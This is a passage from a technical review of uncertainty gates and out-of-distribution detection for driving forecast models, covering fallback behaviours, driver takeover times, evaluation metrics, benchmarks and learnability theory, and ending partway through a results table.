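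When the gate is closed, the robot walks without the camera, using sensors that measure its joints and movement. Wang and colleagues considered multiplying the visual information by the score instead of switching it on and off. They rejected this because the controller had trained only with full visual information or none, so partly suppressed information would have been unfamiliar to it.

They also tested the score with a plain threshold of 0.5. It caught 96.9 per cent of corrupted images of the types used in training, but only 76.0 per cent of two new types, stripes and reflections. The AUROC barely fell, from 0.999 to 0.995, so the score still separated good images from corrupted ones, and the misses came from where the threshold was set. The gate closed wrongly on at most 0.4 per cent of good images, but at the controller's 50 steps a second, that rate would come to 720 steps an hour.

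In simulation with badly corrupted images, the robot crossed ordinary terrain in 95 to 100 per cent of attempts, depending on the type of terrain. A version that was trained to walk without vision but had no gate or uncertainty estimate succeeded in 73 to 96 per cent. Most of the robustness therefore came from having learned to walk without vision. Wang and colleagues did not test the robot with a single threshold, so the benefit of hysteresis is unknown.

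This evidence comes from a walking robot, which can feel its way forward with its legs, while a car without a usable forecast has no comparable way to sense the road ahead. The two thresholds could still suit a car, since they let it withhold doubtful forecasts quickly and wait longer before using forecasts again. However, each false closure also lasts longer, and developers would have to include that extra time when they count how long the car goes without a forecast.

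## What the car does when the model abstains

A car travelling at 108 km/h covers 30 metres every second that the model abstains. During that time, the system can output nothing, switch to a simpler rule or another sensor, drive more cautiously, alert the driver, or bring the car to a controlled stop. The choice depends on the time left, the car's hardware, and whether the driver is watching the road.

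| Fallback | Time needed | Hardware needed | Driver's attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | None | None | Full, because the driver gets no help |
| Switch to a simpler rule or another sensor | A fraction of a second if the substitute is already running | A sensor that the same conditions do not affect | Same as before the switch |
| Drive more cautiously | A few seconds to lose speed | Control of the car's speed | Same as before in driver assistance |
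| Alert the driver | Usually several seconds | A display, sound or vibration | The driver must be able to respond |
| Stop in a controlled way | About 15 seconds from motorway speed | Brakes, steering and enough working sensors to stay in lane | None if the car can stop by itself |

A simpler rule might estimate the time to impact by dividing the distance to the vehicle ahead by the closing speed, and brake when that time falls below a limit. With a gap of 40 metres and a closing speed of 10 metres per second, impact is four seconds away. The rule needs no training data, but it cannot anticipate a car pulling out of a side road. It also needs a reliable distance reading, which radar can still supply when mud covers the camera lens.

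Slowing from 108 to 90 km/h at a gentle 2 metres per second squared takes 2.5 seconds. The lower speed shortens a later emergency stop, at 8 metres per second squared, from 56 to 39 metres. A gentle stop from 108 km/h takes 15 seconds and 225 metres, during which the car must stay in its lane and track traffic without the model's forecast. Braking hard stops the car in less than four seconds, but the driver behind may not react in time, and a car standing in a traffic lane is a hazard.

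Designers can also combine fallbacks. In the simulator used for *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, the car asked the driver to take over, repeated a warning tone every five seconds and came to a standstill after 30 seconds. This sequence suits a limit that the car can see coming, such as the end of a mapped road, but not a sudden hazard. *Adaptive neuro-fuzzy risk index for safe and interpretable lane-change decisions* gives a rule for telling the two cases apart. The time available is

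T = (d_hazard − d_safe) / v,

where d_hazard is the distance to the hazard, d_safe the smallest safe distance and v the car's speed. The system compares T with the time the driver needs to look up, take the controls and steady the car. With a hazard 120 metres ahead, a safe distance of 20 metres and a speed of 25 metres per second, T is four seconds. If the driver needs five, the system escalates the warning and starts braking or stabilizing the car itself.

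### When danger and novelty coincide

A gate is likely to close in many of the situations where a warning matters most, because hazards such as a deer on the road or an overturned lorry are rare in training data.

Suppose a car with a collision model encounters 100 hazardous moments, and the gate withholds the model's forecast in 30 of them. The model detects 90 per cent of the other 70 hazards, which is 63, and would have detected half of the 30, which is 15. Without a gate, the driver gets 78 correct warnings. If the system stays silent whenever the model abstains, the driver gets 63. The gate correctly flagged the 30 unfamiliar moments, where the model is less reliable, but warning the driver in half of them is still better than warning in none.

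| Response when the gate closes | Correct warnings | General alert or slower car only | No help |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 78 | 0 | 22 |
| Silence | 63 | 0 | 37 |
| Alert the driver | 63 | 30 | 7 |
| Slow down | 63 | 30 | 7 |
| Pass on any warning, otherwise alert or slow down | 78 | 15 | 7 |

An alert that the system cannot judge the road is less useful than a collision warning because it does not tell the driver what is wrong. If the alert prevents a share r of the harm that a correct warning would prevent, alerting the driver is worth 63 + 30r correct warnings. This is better than having no gate only if r is above one half. The same calculation applies to slowing down.

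The option in the last row avoids this loss because the gate withholds a forecast of "no danger" in unfamiliar conditions but lets a collision warning through. But false warnings also get through, and the model may produce many of them in fog or when the lens is dirty.

Harmless closures, in which the gate closes when there is no hazard, are the main difficulty for any response other than silence. Suppose a driver meets one hazardous moment every 50 hours and the gate also makes one harmless closure an hour. In 5,000 hours there are 100 hazardous moments, 30 useful closures and 5,000 harmless ones, so only one alert in 168 coincides with a hazard. Slowing down works even if the driver has learned to ignore the alert, but the car would also slow down 5,000 times unnecessarily, which RiskMonitor's braking test did not take into account.

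### A veto on uncertain moments

Xu and Sankar (2026), in *Gating Before Commitment*, ran into this difficulty with a gate that blocks a planned manoeuvre instead of a forecast. Ten times a second, a small language model reads a text description of the nearest road users, including their positions and closing speeds. It labels the main one's intention as yield, block, merge, pass or uncertain. The score is

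s = (1 − c) + d,

where c is the model's confidence in the label and d, between 0 and 1, measures how badly the label conflicts with the observed and planned motion. The system smooths the score over time. When it exceeds a threshold, the gate blocks sideways corrections and steers the planned path back towards the centre of the lane.

The first version of the gate counted the label "uncertain" as half a conflict (d = 0.5). In 5.9 minutes of ordinary driving, it triggered falsely nine times, each during a routine pass that the model had labelled "uncertain". The second version counts that label as no conflict and cannot trigger while the label applies. False triggers fell from 1.54 to 0.341 a minute, which would still be about 20 an hour.

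The researchers also tested this veto on a rule that ignores the language model's other answers and triggers when the motion crosses the lane. The veto removed all four of the rule's false triggers in the same ordinary driving. But it also delayed the rule on two crash clips that served as boundary checks, in which the driver lost control after passing another vehicle. The rule alone triggered before the car began to drift. With the veto, it triggered 1.0 and 1.5 seconds after the drift began, because the model was also uncertain at the moments that gave early warning.

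These results rest on only five failures, two of them boundary checks, and the four false triggers came from less than six minutes of driving. Xu and Sankar say five clips are too few to tell whether the early triggers were a real signal or a coincidence. "Uncertain" was also the most common label in the training data, so the veto may be blocking triggers at random. On motorway recordings, the second version triggered falsely 7.5 times a minute, largely because the lane detector looked for a yellow centre line that those roads did not have.

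In the main case, a replay of a real crash, the gate triggered 68 milliseconds after the drift began and 166 milliseconds before the car would have left its corridor. The car stayed in the corridor in all ten replays, but the decisions were identical each time, so the ten replays count as one success. The test also used a simple substitute for the car's real planner. In the other four clips, the car was already at the edge of the corridor when the gate triggered, and the correction did not keep it inside.

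### Treating unfamiliar futures as unsafe

A latent safety filter checks where a proposed action would lead and replaces it with a safer one if necessary. It does this using a world model, a network that predicts the next latent representation from the current one and the proposed action.

An ordinary filter of this kind can fail because the world model wrongly predicts a safe outcome. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a simulated car steered into a forbidden area that the training data did not cover. In the model's predicted images, the car jumped out of the area to a safe place. A novelty score applied only to the predicted representation would miss this error, as it would miss the pavement that Hydra predicted in place of an obstacle.

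Their filter, UNISafe, therefore scores the step from one representation to the next. Several networks predict the result of the proposed action, and the uncertainty u measures their disagreement after removing the randomness that each network expects. The safety margin for a predicted state is

m = min(ℓ, κ(ε − u)),

where ℓ is the margin to failures the model has learned to recognize, ε is the largest acceptable uncertainty and κ is a positive scaling factor. A negative margin counts as a failure, so the filter treats an unfamiliar future like a crash. Seo and colleagues set ε by conformal calibration on whole recorded trajectories.

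The filter also has to look further than one step. Leaving out a discount factor used in training, it gives each state the value

V = min(m, max V′),

where max V′ is the value of the next state after the best available action. V is negative if the car is already in a failure or if every action eventually leads to one. Suppose m is 0.6 now, and ε and κ are both 1. Driving straight on leads to a state with ℓ = 0.5 and u = 1.3, so its margin is min(0.5, −0.3) = −0.3. Braking leads to a state with ℓ = 0.4 and u = 0.7, so its margin is 0.3. If nothing worse follows, the filter rejects driving straight on and brakes, although the model recognizes no known hazard ahead.

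In the simplest test, a simulated car had to avoid areas that none of its 1,000 training trajectories had entered. The filter recognized 95 per cent of unsafe states and accepted 93 per cent of safe ones. A version that scored only the predicted representation recognized 56 per cent of unsafe states. Raising the threshold ε by 0.3 reduced the share of unsafe states recognized from 95 to 43 per cent.

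In a harder test, a simulated robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. The table gives the results for 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Succeeded | Failed | Ran out of time | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe with a plain measure of disagreement | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

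Treating unfamiliar futures as failures cut the failure rate from 30 to 20 per cent, but the filter had to replace more than a third of the arm's actions. The plain measure, which does not remove expected randomness, was slightly safer, but the arm often failed to finish. A car with this filter might stop where it could safely have driven on. The researchers also tried the filter on a real arm playing Jenga. When they replayed 50 action sequences that had made the tower collapse, it prevented more failures than the filter for known failures did.

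The method assumes that the system starts in a safe, familiar state and that no unknown disturbance appears. It can keep a car from driving into unfamiliar conditions, but it is less suited to fog that forms around the car. In that fog, every action might lead to an unfamiliar state, leaving the filter without a good alternative. Even stopping could count as unfamiliar if the training data contained few motorway stops.

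### Rejecting a surprising sensor

If only one sensor is faulty, the car can discard that sensor's readings and keep the forecast. Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues do this by measuring surprise (*World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*). Their world model predicts the latent representation from the past, then computes it again with the new sensor readings. Surprise is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two results, which measures how much the new readings changed the model's prediction.

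In a simplified case with one number, where both distributions have standard deviation σ, the divergence is (difference in means)²/(2σ²). If the model expects 10 with σ = 1, a reading that moves the estimate to 10.5 gives a surprise of 0.125, while one that moves it to 14 gives 8. The system looks for the set of sensors with the lowest surprise and drops the others. Because a missing sensor would otherwise be surprising, the researchers randomly removed sensors during training.

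The tests used CARLA, a driving simulator, with up to five sensors failing and at least one still working. The faults included glare, blocked views and delayed readings. As more sensors failed, the method kept the driving score higher than the alternatives did, and under random pixel noise it matched a model trained on such noise. The score measures how well the car performed its task, so a higher score does not necessarily mean fewer crashes.

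When a car has only one sensor and cannot switch to another, the system reconstructs the image and measures the error. If the error is more than five standard deviations above the average for normal driving, the system cleans the image and checks again. If the cleaned image also fails, the model ignores it and continues from its own prediction until it accepts a new image. At 15 metres per second, a car would travel 30 metres in two seconds on predictions alone, so Zollicoffer and colleagues suggest pulling over or a similar precaution.

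They also applied this version to Cosmos, a large video-generation model. With three quarters of the input corrupted, it raised an average quality score from 0.755 to 0.810, and the score for glare from 0.726 to 0.809. The videos showed a robot pouring, so this is evidence about image quality, not driving.

If a child steps out from behind a van, the camera that detects the child may give the most surprising reading. A system that selects the least surprising set of sensors could then drop the only one that detected the danger. It might be possible to tell faults from hazards by how long they last or whether other sensors agree, but the experiments focused on corrupted readings and provide little evidence on this. A car could reduce the risk by slowing down whenever it drops a sensor.

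### How long drivers take to respond

Alerting the driver works only if the driver has time to respond. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviewed 100 articles on takeovers and defines takeover time as the interval between the request and the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. Takeover time averaged 1.14 seconds in 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers and 2.72 seconds in 520 cases from the research literature. Averages in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The distributions have a long tail of slow responses, so a system designed for the average driver would give many others too little time.

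A driver may move the wheel or pedal before understanding the situation. Liang and colleagues found recommended allowances of 5 to 15 seconds between the takeover request and the point where the system reaches its limit. On average, the allowance exceeded the takeover time by six seconds. With the matching average takeover time of 2.65 seconds, the total is about 8.7 seconds, in which a car at 108 km/h travels 260 metres. Drivers may take a very early request for a false alarm, so a longer allowance is not always better.

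These studies concern conditional automation, in which the driver may do other things until the car asks for help. A driver who is actually supervising should respond faster, but may still have too little time. The annotators who watched collisions for BADAS would have started to react a median of 1.70 seconds before impact. A car travelling at 54 km/h is then 25.5 metres from a stationary obstacle and needs 14 metres for an emergency stop, so the driver has less than 0.8 seconds to start braking. A gate that waits for a specific hazard will often alert the driver too late. Alerts are more promising for lasting changes such as snowfall.

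Production cars may give less notice than this. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, tested two Level 2 cars on a closed track. Neither car issued a takeover request. When they drifted out of a bend, they gave a lane-departure warning only 0.42 to 0.79 seconds before crossing the line, and switched off lane keeping at the same moment. At 60 km/h, neither car recognized an overturned vehicle, a traffic cone or a cardboard box.

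The researchers estimate that drivers need at least 1.87 seconds to take over steering and 4.12 seconds to take over braking. These minimums are uncertain because both include an average of 1.40 seconds between the test driver's intervention and the predicted collision. The drivers were told to wait until a collision was two seconds away or less, so that average reflects the test rules as well as human ability. The two drivers were also young, experienced and expecting trouble.

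### How unreliable warnings affect drivers

Drivers also have to take the alert seriously. In *Examining driving behaviors and trust in an in-vehicle warning system under uncertainty*, Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026) had 36 people drive through a roundabout in a simulator with a system that warned them of an imminent crash. The warnings could come earlier or later than intended, with small timing errors for one group and larger ones for the other. Trust was higher in the group with small errors and rose over time, while it fell in the other group. Large errors also made participants drive less safely.

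In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, Song and Wolfe (2026) found that false alarms were a bigger problem than poor timing. In their first experiment, 46 drivers watched dashcam videos, each containing a hazard, and reported which side it was on. They responded about 0.4 seconds faster when a tone sounded half a second before the hazard began. Even a tone a tenth of a second late helped, and drivers benefited although the tone was missing in a fifth of the trials with warnings.

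In the second experiment, half of the videos contained no hazard, and the tone sometimes sounded anyway. The 48 drivers no longer responded faster to real hazards, even in the group for which four out of five tones were correct. The task may have been too easy for a warning to help much, since drivers were right about 93 per cent of the time. They also heard at least 20 false alarms in one session, and some earlier simulator studies with fewer false alarms found that drivers kept responding to the warnings. But in the example of the hourly closures, only one warning in 168 is correct, which is far worse than four in five.

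Alerting the driver in stages may help. The simulator study *When there is no rush to take over* compared a single takeover request with one in three stages: information, a warning and a command. With the staged request, the 32 participants looked at the road and took over faster, and they trusted the system more. A car could use the first stage for a quiet notice that its forecasts have become unreliable, and keep the louder stages for signs of danger.

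The car could also continuously display the system's confidence. Lee and Pitts, in *Sometimes right, sometimes wrong*, tested such displays with 20 people in a simulator. Participants made more correct takeover decisions and trusted the system more when the displayed confidence matched the system's actual reliability. A novelty score would need further calibration before being displayed this way.

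## How gates are tested and scored

Researchers test a gate by running it on recorded or simulated cases and comparing its scores with labels. In some tests the labels mark forecasts that turned out badly, and in others they mark inputs from unfamiliar conditions. Readers need to know which kind of label the researchers used before they can interpret a result.

### The measures

Suppose 100 of a model's 1,000 forecasts fail, and a gate rejects 200 forecasts, including 70 of the failures. Coverage is 80 per cent. Of the 800 forecasts let through, 30 fail, so selective risk falls from 10 to 3.75 per cent. Rejecting 200 forecasts at random would remove about 20 failures and leave about 80 among the other 800, so selective risk would stay at about 10 per cent.

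The gate catches 70 per cent of the failures and rejects 130 of the 900 good forecasts, a false-positive rate of 14.4 per cent. These figures apply to a single threshold, while other measures combine results from many thresholds or take time into account.

| Measure | What it tells a developer | Result of guessing in the example |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | How often a random failure scores above a random success | 0.5 |
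| Average precision | How many of the highest-scoring cases are failures | 0.10, the share of failures |
| False-positive rate at 95% detection | How many good forecasts the car loses if the gate must catch 95% of failures | 95% |
| Area under the risk–coverage curve | The error rate among accepted forecasts, averaged over all coverages | 10% |
| Detection delay | How long after conditions change the alarm sounds | Depends on the false-alarm rate |
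| False alarms per hour or kilometre | How often the gate interrupts ordinary driving | Depends on the threshold |

To calculate average precision, researchers rank the cases by score. At each failure, they calculate the share of cases up to and including that one that are failures, and then they average these shares. If the ranking is failure, success, failure, success, success, the shares are 1 and 2/3, and the average precision is 0.83.

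Average precision, unlike AUROC, depends on how common failures are. Suppose only 10 of the 1,000 forecasts fail, and the gate still catches 70 per cent of failures and rejects 14.4 per cent of good forecasts. It rejects 7 failures and 143 good forecasts, so fewer than one in twenty rejections are correct, compared with more than one in three in the original example. A test set that over-represents failures therefore makes rejections look more reliable than they would be on the road.

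The false-positive rate at 95 per cent detection, often written FPR95, has two versions. In many papers on OOD detection, the threshold passes 95 per cent of familiar inputs, and FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar inputs that also pass. A safety engineer usually needs the other version, in which the threshold catches 95 per cent of failures and FPR95 is the share of non-failures that it also flags.

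Detection delay is the time from the change in conditions to the alarm. Researchers need to report it with the false-alarm rate, because a gate that is always closed has no delay. They also need to count the changes that the gate never detects. A gate that detects nine changes after half a second each and misses the tenth still has an average delay of half a second over the detected changes. The number of false alarms per kilometre depends on speed. A gate with one false alarm an hour has one every 100 kilometres on a motorway at 100 km/h, but one every 20 kilometres in city traffic at 20 km/h.

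### Comparing two gates

A stricter threshold usually lowers selective risk, so two gates can be compared fairly only at equal coverage. The example below applies two gates to the same 1,000 forecasts.

| Coverage | Gate A: failures rejected | Gate A: selective risk | Gate B: failures rejected | Gate B: selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 70 | 3.75% | 60 | 5.0% |
| 60% | 90 | 1.7% | 85 | 2.5% |

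Gate A can have a lower risk than gate B at both 80 and 60 per cent coverage but still seem worse if one paper reports A's risk at 80 per cent coverage (3.75 per cent) and another reports B's at 60 per cent (2.5 per cent).

The area under the risk–coverage curve avoids having to choose a single coverage. In the example, it is 10 per cent for a random gate and about 0.5 per cent for a gate that ranks every failure above every success. But it includes coverages such as 20 per cent, at which a driving system would be useless. It also depends on the forecasting model. With a model that has a 5 per cent error rate, a random gate has an area of 5 per cent, half its area in the example.

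Averaging over all kinds of driving can also make a gate look better than it is. Suppose 84 of the 100 failures occur among 200 forecasts at junctions. A gate that rejects every forecast at a junction has an AUROC of 0.86 and a selective risk of 2 per cent at 80 per cent coverage, which beats gate A. Yet it does not separate good junction forecasts from bad ones, and a map could replace it. Researchers can detect this by scoring junctions and other roads separately, or by including a simple rule as a baseline. Advani and colleagues use a stronger baseline of this kind, a monitor without access to the latent representation.

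### Making an OOD test

| Test | Advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Another city or dataset | Real roads and real behaviour | Camera, map and place may all change at once, while many scenes stay ordinary |
| Held-out weather | Conditions that cars will meet | Snow often comes with a different season or place |
| Synthetic corruption | The same scene with and without the change | Painted fog does not make the recorded drivers slow down |
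| Simulated hazards | Crashes without danger, and road users that can react | The simulator itself may look unfamiliar to the gate |
| Recorded failures | Real errors with real consequences | Few cases, and a bias towards events that somebody saved |

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives a way to check what such a test leaves out. Its example is a traffic-sign detector for European roads. A Chinese sign is outside the detector's operational design domain (ODD). A rare European sign is inside the ODD, but the training images may contain too few examples of it. The detector may also fail to learn a sign that the images cover well, because of how the developers trained the detector. A test built from another continent's roads covers only the first problem, signs outside the ODD.

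They also list faults in the car itself as causes of shift, such as a camera mounting that wears and vibrates, or software that reads a Fahrenheit temperature as Celsius. A test of new cities and weather doesn't include these faults unless the researchers add them.

Another option is to hold out a manoeuvre, as *Forecasting the Past* did with the Argoverse recordings. For its speed test, the study removed every path whose highest speed exceeded the median speed in the training data. That must have been at least half of the paths. A rule based on the vehicle's current speed would probably have flagged many of them without a network.

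For its turning tests, it multiplied neighbouring steps of each path,

φ = Σ_i (Δx_i Δy_(i+1) − Δy_i Δx_(i+1)),

where Δx and Δy are the changes in position from one point to the next. The sum is positive for a left turn, negative for a right turn and zero for straight driving. As published, the rule for the right-turn test removes every path with a sum below 1. This would remove straight driving and slow left turns too, and leave a training set unlike any that a carmaker would use.

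### The Shifts data

*Shifts* (Malinin, Gal and colleagues, 2021) provides 600,000 traffic scenes recorded by Yandex's self-driving cars. The scenes come from six places, three seasons, three times of day and four kinds of weather. Each lasts ten seconds and includes a detailed map. The model receives the first five seconds and predicts where a vehicle will go in the next five.

The training scenes all come from Moscow without rain or snow. The development set, used for tuning, combines further dry Moscow scenes with shifted scenes from Skolkovo, Innopolis and Modiin. The evaluation set also includes shifted scenes, but from Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor, so researchers can tune a gate on some new places and test it on others. Based on the published averages, about a fifth of the evaluation scenes appear to be shifted.

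Malinin and colleagues score a gate mainly on how well it removes errors, using the area under an error-retention curve. They rank the forecasts by uncertainty, replace the most uncertain ones with the true outcome, and average the remaining error over all forecasts. In the example of 1,000 forecasts, 30 of the 800 kept at 80 per cent coverage are wrong, so the retained error is 3 per cent (30 in 1,000) and the selective risk is 3.75 per cent (30 in 800).

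The retained error falls even when forecasts are rejected at random, because replacing a rejected forecast removes its error. Random rejection gives an area under the curve equal to half the model's overall error, and readers need that figure to judge a result. The measure also assumes that an expert corrects every rejected forecast, but a car has no expert to do this.

The table shows the results on the evaluation set for two kinds of network, alone and in ensembles of five. The error is a version of the negative log-likelihood, which is high when the model gave a low probability to the actual outcome.

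| Model | Overall error | Area under retention curve | Area with random rejection | AUROC for shifted scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple imitation network | 67.9 | 12.9 | 34.0 | 0.528 |
| Ensemble of five | 65.2 | 10.6 | 32.6 | 0.521 |
| Flow-based network | 55.6 | 14.3 | 27.8 | 0.518 |
| Ensemble of five | 56.7 | 15.2 | 28.4 | 0.509 |

The simple ensemble made larger errors overall than the flow-based networks but had the smallest area, because its uncertainty score was better at picking out bad forecasts. The same score was almost useless for recognizing shifted scenes, perhaps partly because many of those scenes were not much harder. The average error of the ensemble's best predicted path was 0.78 metres in dry Moscow and 1.01 metres in the shifted scenes.

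The difference between detecting shifted data and finding errors is clearer in a second task from the collection, temperature forecasting. A measure of disagreement within an ensemble detected shifted weather data with an AUROC of 0.80, compared with 0.66 for the ensemble's total variance, but the total variance was better at finding errors.

The researchers also report F1, which combines precision and recall in recognizing good forecasts. Abstaining earns little credit under F1 when most forecasts are good. In the example, the gate scores 90.6 per cent, lower than the 94.7 per cent from accepting all 1,000 forecasts.

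A competition in 2021 used the Shifts data. *3rd Place Solution for NeurIPS 2021 Shifts Challenge* (Tseng, Lin and colleagues, 2021) reports an area of 8.637. Better forecasts and better rejection both reduce the area, so a developer cannot tell from this figure alone how much of the gain came from the uncertainty score.

### A benchmark from 2026

*Drive the Thoughts* tests monitors for a driving model that writes out its reasoning before it plans a path. The main comparison uses 100 pairs of reasoning and path, and in 26 of them the path does not match the reasoning. The researchers kept only pairs with reliable reasoning, since a match with incoherent or dangerous reasoning would mean little. On the road, a monitor would also have to handle unreliable reasoning.

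A path can match the reasoning and still be dangerous, so the researchers labelled safety separately. They ran the driving model in a simulator on 117 hazardous or unusual scenes and found 19 reasoning-path pairs with reliable reasoning but an unsafe path. After two annotators settled the doubtful cases, 15 remained.

Two of the monitors are autoencoders, which the researchers had to retrain on images from the simulator. They trained each one three times, from different starting points, on 125,969 images from 630 scenes. None of these scenes appears in the benchmark, which is good practice. The benchmark's main weakness is its small number of positive cases.

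### Common faults in tests

If researchers cut drives into overlapping windows and put a random fifth of the windows in the test set, about 96 per cent of the test windows will have an immediate, nearly identical neighbour in the training set. Familiar test windows then score as more familiar than new driving would, so the gate seems to separate them easily from unfamiliar ones. A failure score can likewise memorize the bad moments of a particular drive. Splitting by drive prevents most of this, but two drives along the same street may still share parked cars and roadworks, so splitting by place is safer.

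**Choices made on the test data.** A threshold chosen on the test set is partly fitted to chance patterns in that set, and so is the choice of layer, of the number of clusters, or of whether a high or a low score counts as unfamiliar. On a test with 26 positive and 74 negative cases, the best of 20 independent, uninformative scores would have an AUROC of about 0.62 on average. FPR95 always has this problem, because researchers calculate it by setting the threshold on the test cases. Developers should therefore also report results at a threshold fixed beforehand, as Qiu and colleagues did with their driver-monitoring gate.

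Some tests use unfamiliar data that are too easy to detect. Research on image classification often tests whether a detector trained on handwritten digits can flag pictures of textures as unfamiliar. In driving, dense fog and a different camera are similarly easy cases. Keser and colleagues found light fog much harder to detect than dense fog, so a useful test covers several strengths of each change.

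A monitor's measured error rates are imprecise when the test includes few events. If a monitor caught 12 of 15 unsafe paths, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55 to 93 per cent. Even if it caught all 15, the rate could be as low as 82 per cent. Rare false alarms are just as hard to measure. After ten hours without a false alarm, the true rate could still be 0.3 an hour. A tester would need about 300 hours without a false alarm to show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below one in 100 hours. These calculations assume independent events, and the uncertainty is greater if several events come from the same drive.

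In an open-loop test, the model makes forecasts on a recording but does not control the car, and other road users move as they did when recorded. Such a test can measure the error of a path fairly well, but it cannot show whether abstaining helps, because the other road users do not react. If the gate makes the car brake, the recorded driver behind neither slows down nor hits it. If the planned path crosses a pedestrian's, the pedestrian keeps walking, although a real one might have stopped. Closed-loop simulation lets the car's actions change the scene, but its results depend on how realistically the simulated road users behave.

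### When OOD detection can be learned

Better test design cannot remove a more basic limit. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked when a detector trained only on familiar data can be relied on for a whole set of possible shifts. In their definition, each shift pairs a familiar distribution with an unfamiliar one, and the test data mix the two in an unknown proportion. Let D be such a pair and R_D(h) the expected loss of detector h on the mixture. OOD detection is learnable for a set of shifts if there is one algorithm A such that

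E[R_D(A(S)) − inf_h R_D(h)] ≤ ε(n) for every D in the set,

where S is a sample of n familiar examples, inf_h R_D(h) is the lowest loss that any available detector can approach, and ε(n) falls to zero as n grows.

Overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs usually makes this impossible. Suppose familiar inputs lie evenly between 0 and 2 and unfamiliar ones between 1 and 3. A detector can avoid all mistakes on familiar inputs by accepting everything, or on unfamiliar inputs by rejecting everything, but it can't do both. If half the inputs are unfamiliar, even the best detector is wrong a quarter of the time. Whether it should accept or reject inputs between 1 and 2 depends on what share of inputs are unfamiliar, which can't be learned from the training data.

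Fang and colleagues express this as a condition that any learnable set of shifts must satisfy:

inf_h R^α(h) = (1 − α) inf_h R^in(h) + α inf_h R^out(h),

where α is the share of unfamiliar inputs and R^in and R^out are the losses on each kind. It has to hold for every α from 0 up to, but not including, 1. In the example with α = 0.5, the left side is 0.25 and the right side is zero.

| Possible shifts | Is OOD detection learnable? |
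|---|---|
| Any, with overlap allowed | No, unless the detectors to choose from are trivial |
| Any without overlap | For fully connected networks, only if the number of possible inputs is finite and the network is large enough |
| A finite number of familiar distributions, with bounded inputs | Only if, for each of them, one detector is nearly the best both on the familiar data and on every unfamiliar distribution paired with it |
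| Familiar and unfamiliar inputs separated by a fixed gap, with suitably bounded inputs | Yes, with a suitable choice of detectors |

The finite case helps little in practice because the number of possible digital clips, though finite, is so large. A BADAS-3.0 clip has about 3.1 million colour values, each with 256 levels, so there are 256 to the power of 3.1 million possible clips.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, also proved similar impossibility results for AUROC, a measure that doesn't depend on a threshold. A single ranking would have to suit every possible unfamiliar distribution, which is impossible when different distributions overlap with different parts of the familiar data.

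Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, are more optimistic about some cases. They let the algorithm collect examples until it has enough, rather than requiring a fixed number to be enough for every shift in the set. A lack of overlap between the familiar and unfamiliar distributions still does not make OOD detection learnable in general, but it does if the densities of either group change smoothly enough, or if the gap between the groups is wider than some known distance τ.

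With such a gap, their general procedure amounts to a nearest-neighbour gate that accepts every input within τ of a training example. It can need an enormous number of examples. If familiar inputs filled a cube with sides of 10τ, five examples could cover it in one dimension, but ten dimensions would require at least 3.9 billion. Real driving data probably occupy a much smaller part of the space, and Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that such regularities may explain why detectors work in practice.

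The theorems mean that a gate's success on the shifts chosen for testing, such as fog and a new city, does not by itself support a claim about untested shifts, such as snow or an overturned lorry. Such a claim requires an assumption that links the tested shifts to the untested ones, such as a gap in the latent representation. Developers cannot verify a gap for conditions they have never recorded, but they can partly test the assumption by withholding whole kinds of shift from everyone who designs or tunes the gate and reporting the result for each kind separately.

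The theorems are about recognizing unfamiliar inputs, not bad forecasts, and they do not imply that a gate will fail on any particular shift. A path prediction model may be unable to distinguish a dry street in Tel Aviv from one in Moscow, so a gate that accepts one also accepts the other. Under the Shifts labels, accepting the Tel Aviv street is a missed detection, even though the forecast may be good.

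## Whether access to the latent representation improves the gate

A gate that uses the latent representation needs access to the forecasting model's internals, which a supplier may keep secret, whereas a gate that uses only the car's own motion and the forecast works with any model. Internal access is therefore worth demanding only if it lets the gate block more bad forecasts or fewer good ones.

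### The case for looking inside

The end-to-end planner VAD outputs a path of six positions over the next three seconds, or twelve numbers. It computes the path from a planning representation of 512 numbers, so the path may leave out information that a gate could use. A straight path past a parked van looks the same whether or not the network has detected a pedestrian behind the van, but the 512 numbers may differ. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* similarly assumes that a robot network's internal representation of an action contains signs of coming failure that the action itself and the camera images do not.

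Information theory supports part of this argument. If F records whether the forecast fails, w is the information available without internal access and z is the latent representation, then

I(F; w, z) ≥ I(F; w),

where I measures how much the inputs reveal about F. Adding z can't reduce the information available. But the two sides are equal if w already contains everything in z that bears on failure. A monitor trained on limited data can even get worse, because 512 extra inputs give it more chance patterns to fit.

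### An audit of a planner

Advani and colleagues tested this on the VAD planner with nuScenes recordings. Their monitor without internal access received 24 numbers: 12 for the planned path, nine for the car's own motion and three for the driving command, such as turning or going straight. A second monitor received VAD's planning representation, and a third received both. All three were small networks with two hidden layers, trained to predict the frozen planner's failures. The researchers also fitted Gaussian mixtures to VAD's front-camera features and to its bird's-eye-view features, and used the mixtures to score novelty.

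A frame counted as a failure if the planned path was more than 2 metres from the human driver's path on average, or if it hit a road user that the human's path avoided. This happened in 1,606 of 5,119 test frames, so guessing would give an average precision of 0.314.

| Information the monitor used | AUROC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Front-camera features (novelty) | 0.500 | 0.312 |
| Bird's-eye-view features (novelty) | 0.526 | 0.320 |
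| Ego state and command | 0.753 | 0.546 |
| Planned path and command | 0.815 | 0.666 |
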